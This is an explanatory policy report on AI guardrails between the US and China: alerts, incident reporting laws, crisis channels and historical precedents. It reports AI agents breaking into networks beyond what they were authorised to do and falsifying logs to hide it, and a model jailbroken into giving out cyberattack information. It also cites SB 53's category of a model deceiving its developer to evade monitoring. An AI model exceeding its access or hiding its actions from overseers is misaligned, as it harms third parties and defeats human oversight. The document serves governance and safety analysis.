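# AI guardrails between rival states: risk alerts, incident reporting, common standards, crisis communication and limits on high-risk uses

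## What guardrails between AI rivals are meant to prevent

Guardrails between AI rivals are practices that competing states agree on to make a crisis less likely or less harmful, without either side having to stop competing. The main rivals are the United States and China. Officials, researchers and companies have proposed five kinds of guardrails: risk alerts, incident reporting, interoperable standards, crisis communication, and limits on high-risk uses.

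These guardrails are meant for situations like this hypothetical one. A US company sets several hundred AI agents to look for weaknesses in a client's network. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) Someone has entered the wrong range of network addresses, so the agents break into a hospital in Chengdu and knock out its admissions system. Chinese security officials check the logs and find that the intrusion came from American addresses, before anyone at the company knows about it.

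Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave a similar example to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He thought the two governments would probably focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, for instance when an AI system forces a hospital to close through a cyberattack that nobody intended.

The officials in Chengdu face a problem of attribution, which means finding out who or what caused the event and whether anyone intended it. The addresses help a little in identifying the source but hardly at all in establishing intent. If Beijing guesses wrong and orders a strike on an American power company's computers, that is a miscalculation, a harmful decision by a state that has misread another's intentions, capabilities or actions. If two hundred other hospitals depend on the same admissions system, the case also involves systemic risk, the risk that one failure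 spreads through connected systems and harms many who had no part in it. Had the two governments agreed beforehand to warn each other of runaway agents within hours, the officials would at least have had a reason to wait and a number to call. Such an agreement is a confidence-building measure, a step, often voluntary, by which rival states make their conduct more predictable to each other.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) uses a finer set of terms from earlier work by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. An accident is a malfunction of the AI system, like the break-in itself. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders or operators use AI badly and make a tense situation worse, as a Chinese official would by trusting a program that labels the break-in "state attack". Unintentional conflict arises when uncertainty about what algorithms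 will do keeps states from signalling clearly. In this case, Washington says the agents acted on nobody's orders, and Beijing cannot tell whether that is true.

### An accident that looks like an attack

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that possible incidents include both accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The two can be hard to tell apart from logs. When agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. An investigator would normally take falsified logs as a sign of intent, but these came from a safety exercise.

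Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The United States and Australia are allies, so Australian officials had good reason to hear the company out, but Chinese officials would have less reason to do so after a similar breach. A commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing cites the Hugging Face case as a reason sustained communication between the US and Chinese governments has become more vital, which is some evidence that people in China see the danger too.

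### Machine speed

Automated systems may act too quickly for either side to ask the other what happened. If the hospital's defences strike back at the intruding machines within seconds, and American software retaliates, the two governments could already be exchanging attacks before an official in either capital has read a message about it.

The military version worries people more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He argues that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* describes a feedback loop in which the forces responding to the initial crisis bring their own AI-enabled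 platforms, each of which creates another chance of a failure or a provocative use.

The best historical example predates modern AI. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. According to Shoker and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby US ship correctly concluded that it was civilian, but he kept quiet because he trusted Aegis over his own judgement. Aegis eventually corrected itself, but the operators stayed with its first reading. People made every important decision, but they deferred to the system when it was wrong and ignored its correction.

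Much writing on the subject sounds more certain than it should about how far this applies to a war started by AI. Liao concedes that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could trigger, escalate or prolong a war. He wants these worked out before the lack of them causes harm.

### Fear of falling behind

This path does not start a crisis by itself, but it makes the others more likely. A company or state that expects its rival to pull ahead has a reason to cut short the testing that would have caught a fault, because extra testing gives the rival more time, or seems to. The pressure should be strongest when the gap is small. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations described such a gap at a panel that VOA covered, saying that the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

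People on both sides talk as if they feel competitive pressure. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Donald Trump telling reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Dario Amodei, the head of the US developer Anthropic, proposed slowing down but warned in the same announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. In China, sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* reports at third hand that Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and advises the state on AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum that development is the main thing. He would restrict only systems that could overstep their design or change their own goals.

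None of this proves that competition has shortened any particular test, and some evidence points the other way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his company had slowed its own development and would do so again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it cannot leave the race. Competition also covers less AI research than it seems to. Shoker and colleagues observe that research into making models safer is largely separate from research into making them more capable, which is why commercial laboratories are often willing to publish their safety work. Rival governments could in principle do the same.

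### One flaw in many places

All copies of an AI model share the same weaknesses, unlike nurses, who each make different mistakes. An input that makes one copy fail can therefore make all of them fail on the same afternoon. If hospitals, banks and ports in several countries have built their services on that model, the failure would affect them all at once, even if their governments are rivals.

Companies in one rival state use AI models built in the other. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that safeguards on closed American models blocked his team from using them against the July attack, so the team turned to an open-source model from China. Roytburg reports this as an argument for open models, and it is a fair one. But it also means that any hidden flaw in the Chinese model would have become part of an American-based company's emergency defences.

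Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes many US experts as insisting that catastrophic AI risk has no borders, and that the effects of a first serious incident in the United States would soon reach other countries. Such spread is plausible, though its likely scale has to be judged more by reasoning than from past incidents. It would be a problem between rivals, and more than a severe outage, because a government whose hospitals and ports fail within the same hour will suspect a coordinated attack.

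### A third party's attack

The victim of a real attack may blame the wrong party. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the policy newsletter Logogram, gives two cases. In the first, non-state actors steal the weights of a frontier model (the learned numbers that make up one of the most capable models of its time), and the weights spread across the world's networks. In the second, someone compromises an AI system, which then attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. In both cases, the evidence points towards the country that built the model, though its government may not have been involved.

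Officials already blur the distinction between where an AI model comes from and who uses it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, defending the American lead after his return from China in November 2026, spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks. His description identifies the models as Chinese but does not specify who is using them.

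Forgery adds to these risks. Shoker and colleagues cite the fake video of March 2022 in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender, and they expect future fakes to be able to hold a live conversation. They also note that in a world with three major military powers, one might have an incentive to exploit crisis communication between the other two.

### Where each guardrail acts

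Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that most measures will rightly aim to prevent incidents, but that others are needed to respond to and contain the incidents that still occur. The five guardrails range from prevention to response and containment. Incident reporting has two rows below because a company sends an incident report to an authority in its own country, while a government sends an incident notice to another government.

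| Guardrail | When it acts | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Risk alert: a warning of a danger that has not yet caused harm | Before harm | An accident that nobody foresaw |
| Incident report | At detection | Misreading abroad, since the other government still knows nothing |
| Incident notice | Between governments, once one of them knows | Machine speed: software can respond before anyone reads the notice |
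| Interoperable standards: definitions, tests and formats that let one side use the other's results without adopting its laws | Before harm, in testing; later, by making reports and notices readable | Attacks by non-state groups, which submit to no agreed tests |
| Crisis communication | During a crisis | The shared flaw, which goes on failing wherever the model runs |
| Limits on high-risk uses | By removing the danger | Everything outside the limit, including an accident in a hospital |

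Fear of falling behind is a factor in every row of the table. Standards and limits come closest to easing it because they can restrain both competitors equally. They are also the hardest to achieve because, as Shoker and colleagues note, states rarely limit their own capabilities without some guarantee that their adversaries will do the same.

### The 2023 workshop

Much of this menu goes back to a workshop that OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Shoker and colleagues published the proceedings in August 2023. The participants borrowed from the Cold War, when rivals set up direct telephone lines, invited each other's observers to military exercises and agreed rules for how their navies should behave when they met. Their list for AI had seven items:

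- crisis hotlines;
- incident sharing;
- model, transparency and system cards, which are documents that set out what a model is for, where it fails and how it did in tests;
- content provenance and watermarks, which help people tell what an AI system produced;
- collaborative red teaming, in which the parties jointly try to make a model misbehave;
- table-top exercises, or rehearsals of a crisis on paper;
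- sharing of datasets and evaluations.

The case for such modest tools was that they are easy to negotiate, change or drop, and often voluntary, so a government can try one without staking its credibility on a treaty. A measure can start small and later become a formal rule. But a partner can also drop a measure when it is needed. The participants acknowledged that they had left questions unsettled, above all which model behaviours would count as an "incident".

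Unlike the present debate, the list does not cover limits on use, and the workshop deliberately excluded cyber risks on the grounds that existing legal and diplomatic work on cyberspace deserved its own forum. VOA reported that by September 2026 Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, had named an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources as a likely trigger for a notice between the two governments.

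### Steps between Washington and Beijing

The two presidents agreed to open talks on AI in the same year as the workshop, but the first round did not take place until May 2024, in Geneva, and the talks stalled. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) attribute this to a mismatch between political and technical counterparts in the delegations. The two sides also seem to have had different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese side appears to have treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the US side, under the National Security Council and the State Department, treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

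Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and each side gets something out of it. They cite the two militaries' standing consultations on maritime safety as proof. The pace of dialogue picked up in 2026, and disputes over chips have not interrupted it so far. The United States tightened its rules on China's access to advanced chips three days before the November summit. China still extended the pause on its own curbs on mineral exports to the United States on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

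- **November 2023, Woodside, near San Francisco:** Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree to start a government dialogue on AI, as a chronology from Fudan University records.
- **May 2024, Geneva:** the two governments hold the first round, on AI risks and global governance, according to Fudan University.
- **November 2024, Lima:** Biden and Xi agree that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls.
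- **May 2026, Beijing:** Trump and Xi agree to hold a government dialogue on AI, reports Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*.
- **September 2026, Washington:** the two governments establish the dialogue and agree to set up a channel for AI incidents, in parallel statements that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces.
- **November 2026, Shenzhen:** Trump and Xi agree, by Bessent's account to CNBC, that humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI, though VOA found no written statement of it.
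- **December 2026, Miami:** the two presidents' next meeting, planned for the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

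## Risk alerts: warnings sent before harm occurs

In the Chengdu case, a useful risk alert would have been a routine notice from Washington, sent a day ahead, that an American company was about to test a client's network with AI agents using a given block of IP addresses. Officials who found those addresses in a hospital's logs would then have had an innocent explanation to check.

Advance notice of a test or exercise is the easiest alert to send, because the sender controls the event and reveals little. Three other kinds concern things the sender has discovered. A developer may find that its new model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. Someone may find a flaw in a system that many organisations already use. Or an intelligence service may learn that a third party, such as a criminal group with stolen model weights, is preparing an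 attack. These alerts are harder to send because warning a rival about a capability reveals the sender's progress, warning it about a flaw gives it something to exploit, and warning it about a third party can expose the sender's informants.

### From detection to withdrawal

Risk alerts need a threshold, a stated level of harm or danger at which an alert is due. Suppose testers at a US laboratory find that a certain string of text bypasses a popular model's safeguards, and that hospitals in the US and China run their admissions software on that model. Without a threshold, the decision to warn China depends on who is on duty and how relations between the two countries stand that week.

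Before the alert goes out, an editor removes the string but keeps the list of affected versions and the advice on protecting them. The alert then has to reach an office in Beijing that can understand it and has the authority to tell hospitals to update the software or disconnect it. If the laboratory later discovers that the string works only on its own test copy, it has to withdraw the alert by the same route, or hospitals that disconnected the software will keep working without a system they need.

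### Advance notice of missile launches

A missile test can look like the start of a nuclear attack, and the United States and the Soviet Union both tested missiles regularly. The *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (May 1988), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. It goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow with their own translators and experts. Unlike a warning about a software flaw, the notice can simply lapse. It is valid for four days, and a side that cancels the launch does not have to send another message.

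The terms let the sender keep some details secret. For a submarine launch, it need only name a body of water or a quarter of an ocean, and it decides how large an impact area to declare.

The two governments reached agreement quickly because the subject was narrow and they had already put very similar language into the draft of START, a much larger treaty on strategic arms. According to the White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the United States proposed making this language a separate agreement in mid-May, and the two sides signed it on 31 May. The agreement has outlasted both START and its successor, New START, which expired in February 2026. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, found no reported disruption since 1988. Russia even gave notice before it fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. However, most compliance information is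 confidential, so this finding rests partly on the fact that neither side has accused the other of breaking the agreement.

A more ambitious US-Russian scheme failed. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an attack from an American submarine. By most accounts Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The scare strengthened the case for sharing more information, and in 2000 the American and Russian governments agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would exchange early-warning data around the clock. The centre never opened, which Alberque and colleagues blame on disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax. They conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail.

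China has had a launch-notice agreement with Russia since 2009 but has resisted one with the United States, citing operational security and the risk of helping foreign intelligence. It did notify Washington, among others, before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. A single voluntary notice is weak evidence of a wider change, but it shows that China's objection has limits.

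For AI, the 1988 model fits only some planned events. States test missiles fairly rarely, but companies test AI models every day, so a duty to announce every test would overwhelm the recipient with messages. A duty to announce large exercises in which agents interact with outside networks looks more workable.

### Software flaws and disease outbreaks

Security researchers have long had to warn about flaws without helping attackers exploit them. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder privately tells the software's maker, who prepares a fix, and the details come out at about the time users can install it. A disclosure deadline keeps the maker from delaying indefinitely. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University allows 45.

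Sharing early warnings of flaws works less well between rival states. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours, which can be well before a fix exists. Some Western analysts suspect that the reports also reach Chinese intelligence. American agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use. Each government therefore has reason to expect the other to exploit a flaw it heard about early.

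The World Health Organization's early-warning work addresses a different weakness, governments' failure to report threats. States must notify the WHO of serious outbreaks, but its staff also scan news reports and websites for signs of unusual illness. They can ask a government to confirm what they find, and it must give a first reply within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. They asked the Chinese government for information the next day. The reply came late, on 3 January, but asking still got them more than waiting for a report would have. No equivalent body for AI has the standing to ask both Washington and Beijing such questions.

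### What AI companies tell each other

The closest thing to a working alert system for AI operates between companies. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They exchange information on flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use it only for listed safety purposes, such as testing models and repairing their own systems.

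Forum members had shared information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no figures and is describing its own scheme. No Chinese company takes part, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

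The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear legal penalties or a competitive disadvantage. Six companies with lawyers and a common agreement can manage those fears, but an American and a Chinese laboratory would find it much harder. According to a Nikkei report cited in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), American negotiators nonetheless intended to ask laboratories on both sides to share threat information.

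The two governments agreed to something narrower in September 2026. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's description of a direct channel for "alerting each other to serious incidents". These alerts would be about events that have already happened. Amodei's proposal to the Security Council did include a global alert system, but Roytburg reports that he put it last, after small agreements that every country could accept and ways to verify them.

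### Mythos Preview and Astra

Two American companies publicly warned about their own models in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that it would restrict Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than most humans at finding security flaws. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Anthropic gave access to 12 US technology companies and 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. In AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, Bessent said the US Treasury had worked with the 11 largest American banks to repair their systems.

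OpenAI followed on 7 August with a statement that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, a model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit severe flaws unknown to the software's makers, or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and moved development into isolated environments. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) reports that the company addressed the warning to the public and to "the safety and security communities". By early September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was over the threshold, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses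 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*.

Some of this reached foreign governments directly, but only friendly ones. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, and a British minister said it had already acted on the results. The institute also tested Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil* reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency was in contact with Anthropic some weeks before the Mythos announcement but had no chance to test the model. Removing sensitive material from an alert also makes it harder for recipients to assess the threat. The same article quotes a spokesman for the Dutch agency as saying that the real impact of the flaws was hard to verify without technical details.

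There is no known direct warning to Beijing about either model. Chinese officials could read the public announcements, and the one about Mythos seems to have had an effect. US officials told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel for AI. Most of those officials are unnamed, and Mythos may have been only part of the reason for the discussions, since a presidential visit was already coming up.

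An alert raised inside the United States left officials in other countries, even allies, less informed. In June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told senior US officials that his researchers had got Fable 5, another of Anthropic's models, to reveal information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. Fortune (2026) lists this warning and concerns about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons the Trump administration cut off foreign access to the model. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had been invited to join Anthropic's restricted programme but then learned that it no longer could, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Two weeks later the administration partly relented and let Anthropic release a related model, Mythos 5, to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos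 to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

### Why most alerts could be false

A fairly good test can still produce mostly false alarms. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that 2% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test catches 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. That makes 67 alerts, of which 18 are true:

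(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

If the errors are independent, there is about a 39% chance that the first three alerts a rival government receives will all be false. Its officials may suspect that the errors are deliberate. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". To officials who think that way, three false warnings about dangerous models would look like a campaign to slow China down, and they may ignore a fourth warning that is real.

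The laboratory can make its alerts more reliable by repeating the test on every flagged model and sending an alert only when both results agree. About 87% of alerts are then true, but the laboratory misses nearly four of the 20 dangerous models instead of two. These figures assume the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if the same team designed both. Testing only the most capable models may help more. If 20% of that smaller group are dangerous, 82% of alerts from a single test are true.

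The harm from a false alarm depends on what the recipient is asked to do. A 27% chance of danger is enough to justify checking logs but far too low to justify shutting down a hospital's computers. An alert should therefore state how confident the sender is. OpenAI did this roughly with the phrase "cannot rule out", and followed it with a firm finding within a month.

### Two reasons to stay silent

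One objection is that an alert reveals a capability. Beijing's reaction to Mythos supports this. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* say that officials there saw such models as potential offensive weapons and asked why Anthropic was denying China access. China has its own reasons to share little, since former US officials openly recommend AI talks as a way to learn about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

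The reply is that companies usually announce these capabilities themselves, so a private message to Beijing would reveal little more. The sender can also be vague, as the 1988 agreement allows for submarines, and warn of what a model can do without explaining how it was built. Advertising a capability may even help. Bessent told CNBC that he doubted China would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead. I find this reply convincing for commercial models, but it fails for a secret military system. An alert would reveal that the system exists, so no government is likely to send one.

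The other objection is that an alert can help readers carry out the attack it warns of. Even if the dangerous string is removed, a skilled reader learns that such a string exists and which model to try. The Frontier Model Forum considers some of its material too hazardous to publish and keeps it within a closed group. Companies can sign contracts to use such material only for defence, but no court could enforce such a promise against Beijing or Washington.

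Coordinated disclosure is a better approach, in which the sender withholds the details of a flaw until a repair is ready, then sends both together. This works when the maker can update every copy, but not for an open model that thousands of organisations have already downloaded, because nobody can force them to install the repair. In that case, the sender can still recommend a protective step without naming the flaw, such as disconnecting the model from patient records, but the recipient has to decide whether it trusts the sender enough to follow the advice.

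## Incident reporting from companies to their own governments

A government may be unable to warn a rival about an AI incident if its own companies have not reported it. If an American company's AI agents break into the hospital in Chengdu, the company will probably find out before any US official does, and it will have reasons to keep quiet, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity. Incident reporting laws are meant to get the facts to officials anyway, ideally including near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't.

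Without such reports, officials may learn of an incident only when journalists report it. In September 2026, Reuters linked OpenAI to AI agents that had hijacked a German website in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had disclosed the incident before. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, US diplomats could have spent four months denying the attack in good faith.

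### What a reporting law has to settle

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows that designing a reporting duty involves many separate choices.

The reporting duty under SB 53 falls on frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In the Chengdu case, that may be the wrong company, because a security firm that runs agents on someone else's model has no duty to report, and the model's developer, which must report, may know nothing about the hospital.

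Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means roughly that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control;
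- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Of these, only deception can cover a near miss. Developers have to report stolen weights only if somebody gets hurt, even if a foreign army stole them. The developer has to report the Chengdu break-in as a loss of control if it kills a patient, but probably doesn't if it only closes admissions for a day.

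The developer must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

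SB 53 keeps these reports out of public records and protects employees who report serious risks, but it gives the company no immunity for what it discloses. The office must review each report and, from January 2027, publish an anonymised annual summary. It may forward reports to the federal government after weighing trade secrets and national security, but SB 53 doesn't give it the power to order a company to fix the problem.

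Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, compare SB 53 and the EU AI Act with their own criteria for international escalation. They find that rules requiring confirmed harm tend to miss the incidents where speed matters most. For example, a developer that detects the theft of its model weights cannot see what the thief does with them. Gomez and Machado also warn against assessing events one at a time, since some harms show up only as a pattern, and against legal tests that nobody can apply under time pressure.

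### The rules in Europe, the United States and China

| Rule | Start date | Who reports to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national market surveillance authorities | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
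| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Underlying duty since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
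| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same four kinds as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| China's cyber incident reporting measures | 1 November 2025 | Network operators, to cyberspace regulators, or to sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure | Incidents of at least the "relatively major" grade, such as a leak of data on over a million people | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others |

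Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed its rules for those systems in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The code of practice matters more for frontier models. Signing it is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act obliges every provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets numerical deadlines for doing so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Article 55 applies to both American and Chinese developers that offer such models in the EU, so officials in Brussels could learn of accidents at companies from both countries.

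New York's deadline is shorter than California's and harder to put off. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has adopted a similar law, and *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring both.

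China's measures instead place the duty to report on the operator whose network suffers the incident. In the Chengdu case, if the outage is serious enough, the hospital must report it within four hours, or within one if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure. The American developer has 15 days to report, even if SB 53 applies. For two weeks, Chinese officials could therefore know that an American address had attacked a hospital while no US officials knew that it was an accident.

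China's closest AI-specific duty to report incidents is in its 2023 rules on generative AI services, which require providers to report illegal content and users' illegal activities to the authorities. The rules were written with chatbots in mind and do not clearly cover a Chinese company whose AI agents break into a foreign network.

Companies in the United States have no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Mission Local noted in September 2026 that the country had no comprehensive federal AI law. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, but the requirement won't take effect until the federal cybersecurity agency issues a final rule, and it puts no duty on the developer of an AI model used in an attack. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that leading AI executives met Trump in late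 September and endorsed self-regulation over government oversight. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act would let companies follow an equivalent federal rule instead if one were adopted.

### Nuclear plants and airlines

Older industries have had decades to work out what to report. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, describes how American nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 1 to 24 hours of discovering an incident, depending on its severity. Most of these incidents hurt nobody. In 2024 a Connecticut plant had to report that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, though there was no sign of an imminent meltdown. The facility is a backup, and the regulator wants to find out about a failed backup before anyone needs it.

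The Commission can also change the rules after an incident. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to a research programme and, in 1980, to new fire safety rules. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Commission stationed at least two of its own staff at every plant. It could do this partly because it licenses a small number of large, fixed sites. No American authority licenses frontier models, so a state office that receives an alarming report has much less leverage over the company.

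Aviation requires accident reports and also has a confidential system for reporting mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

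The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out about it some other way. This immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and the FAA can still record a violation it doesn't punish. NASA removes names from the reports and looks for recurring hazards. The system has collected well over a million reports, but because they are voluntary, they can't show how often a given mistake happens.

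An AI incident reporting system that removes names from reports could give engineers somewhere to describe odd agent behaviour before they know whether it meets a legal definition of an incident. It would be much too slow for an emergency, and removing names might not hide the source when only a handful of companies train frontier models.

### Ortega's three-phase proposal

Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses the nuclear, aviation and biological research rules as templates for a US regime aimed only at national security threats.

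In the preparatory phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. For instance, the developer might claim that its model cannot help a technically skilled person who isn't a cyber expert attack critical infrastructure, and cite a trial in which novices did no better with the model than without it. An incident is any event that weakens one of these claims. If someone gets coaching from the model on attacking an electricity substation, the claim looks false and the developer must report the incident, even if no power is lost.

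In the rapid response phase, the developer has 24 hours from discovering an incident to notify a government agency, through a telephone line or mailbox that staff monitor around the clock. The first message describes what led to the incident, its effects and what the company has done so far. The agency can then coordinate containment, for example by bringing together electricity companies and other departments to restore a grid.

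In the final phase, which Ortega calls "hardening defenses", the agency investigates the cause, with access to the system and the developer's documents. It can then order every relevant developer to fix the weakness, including those that had no incident. This would have helped in the TWA case, where one company learned a lesson that was not passed on to others.

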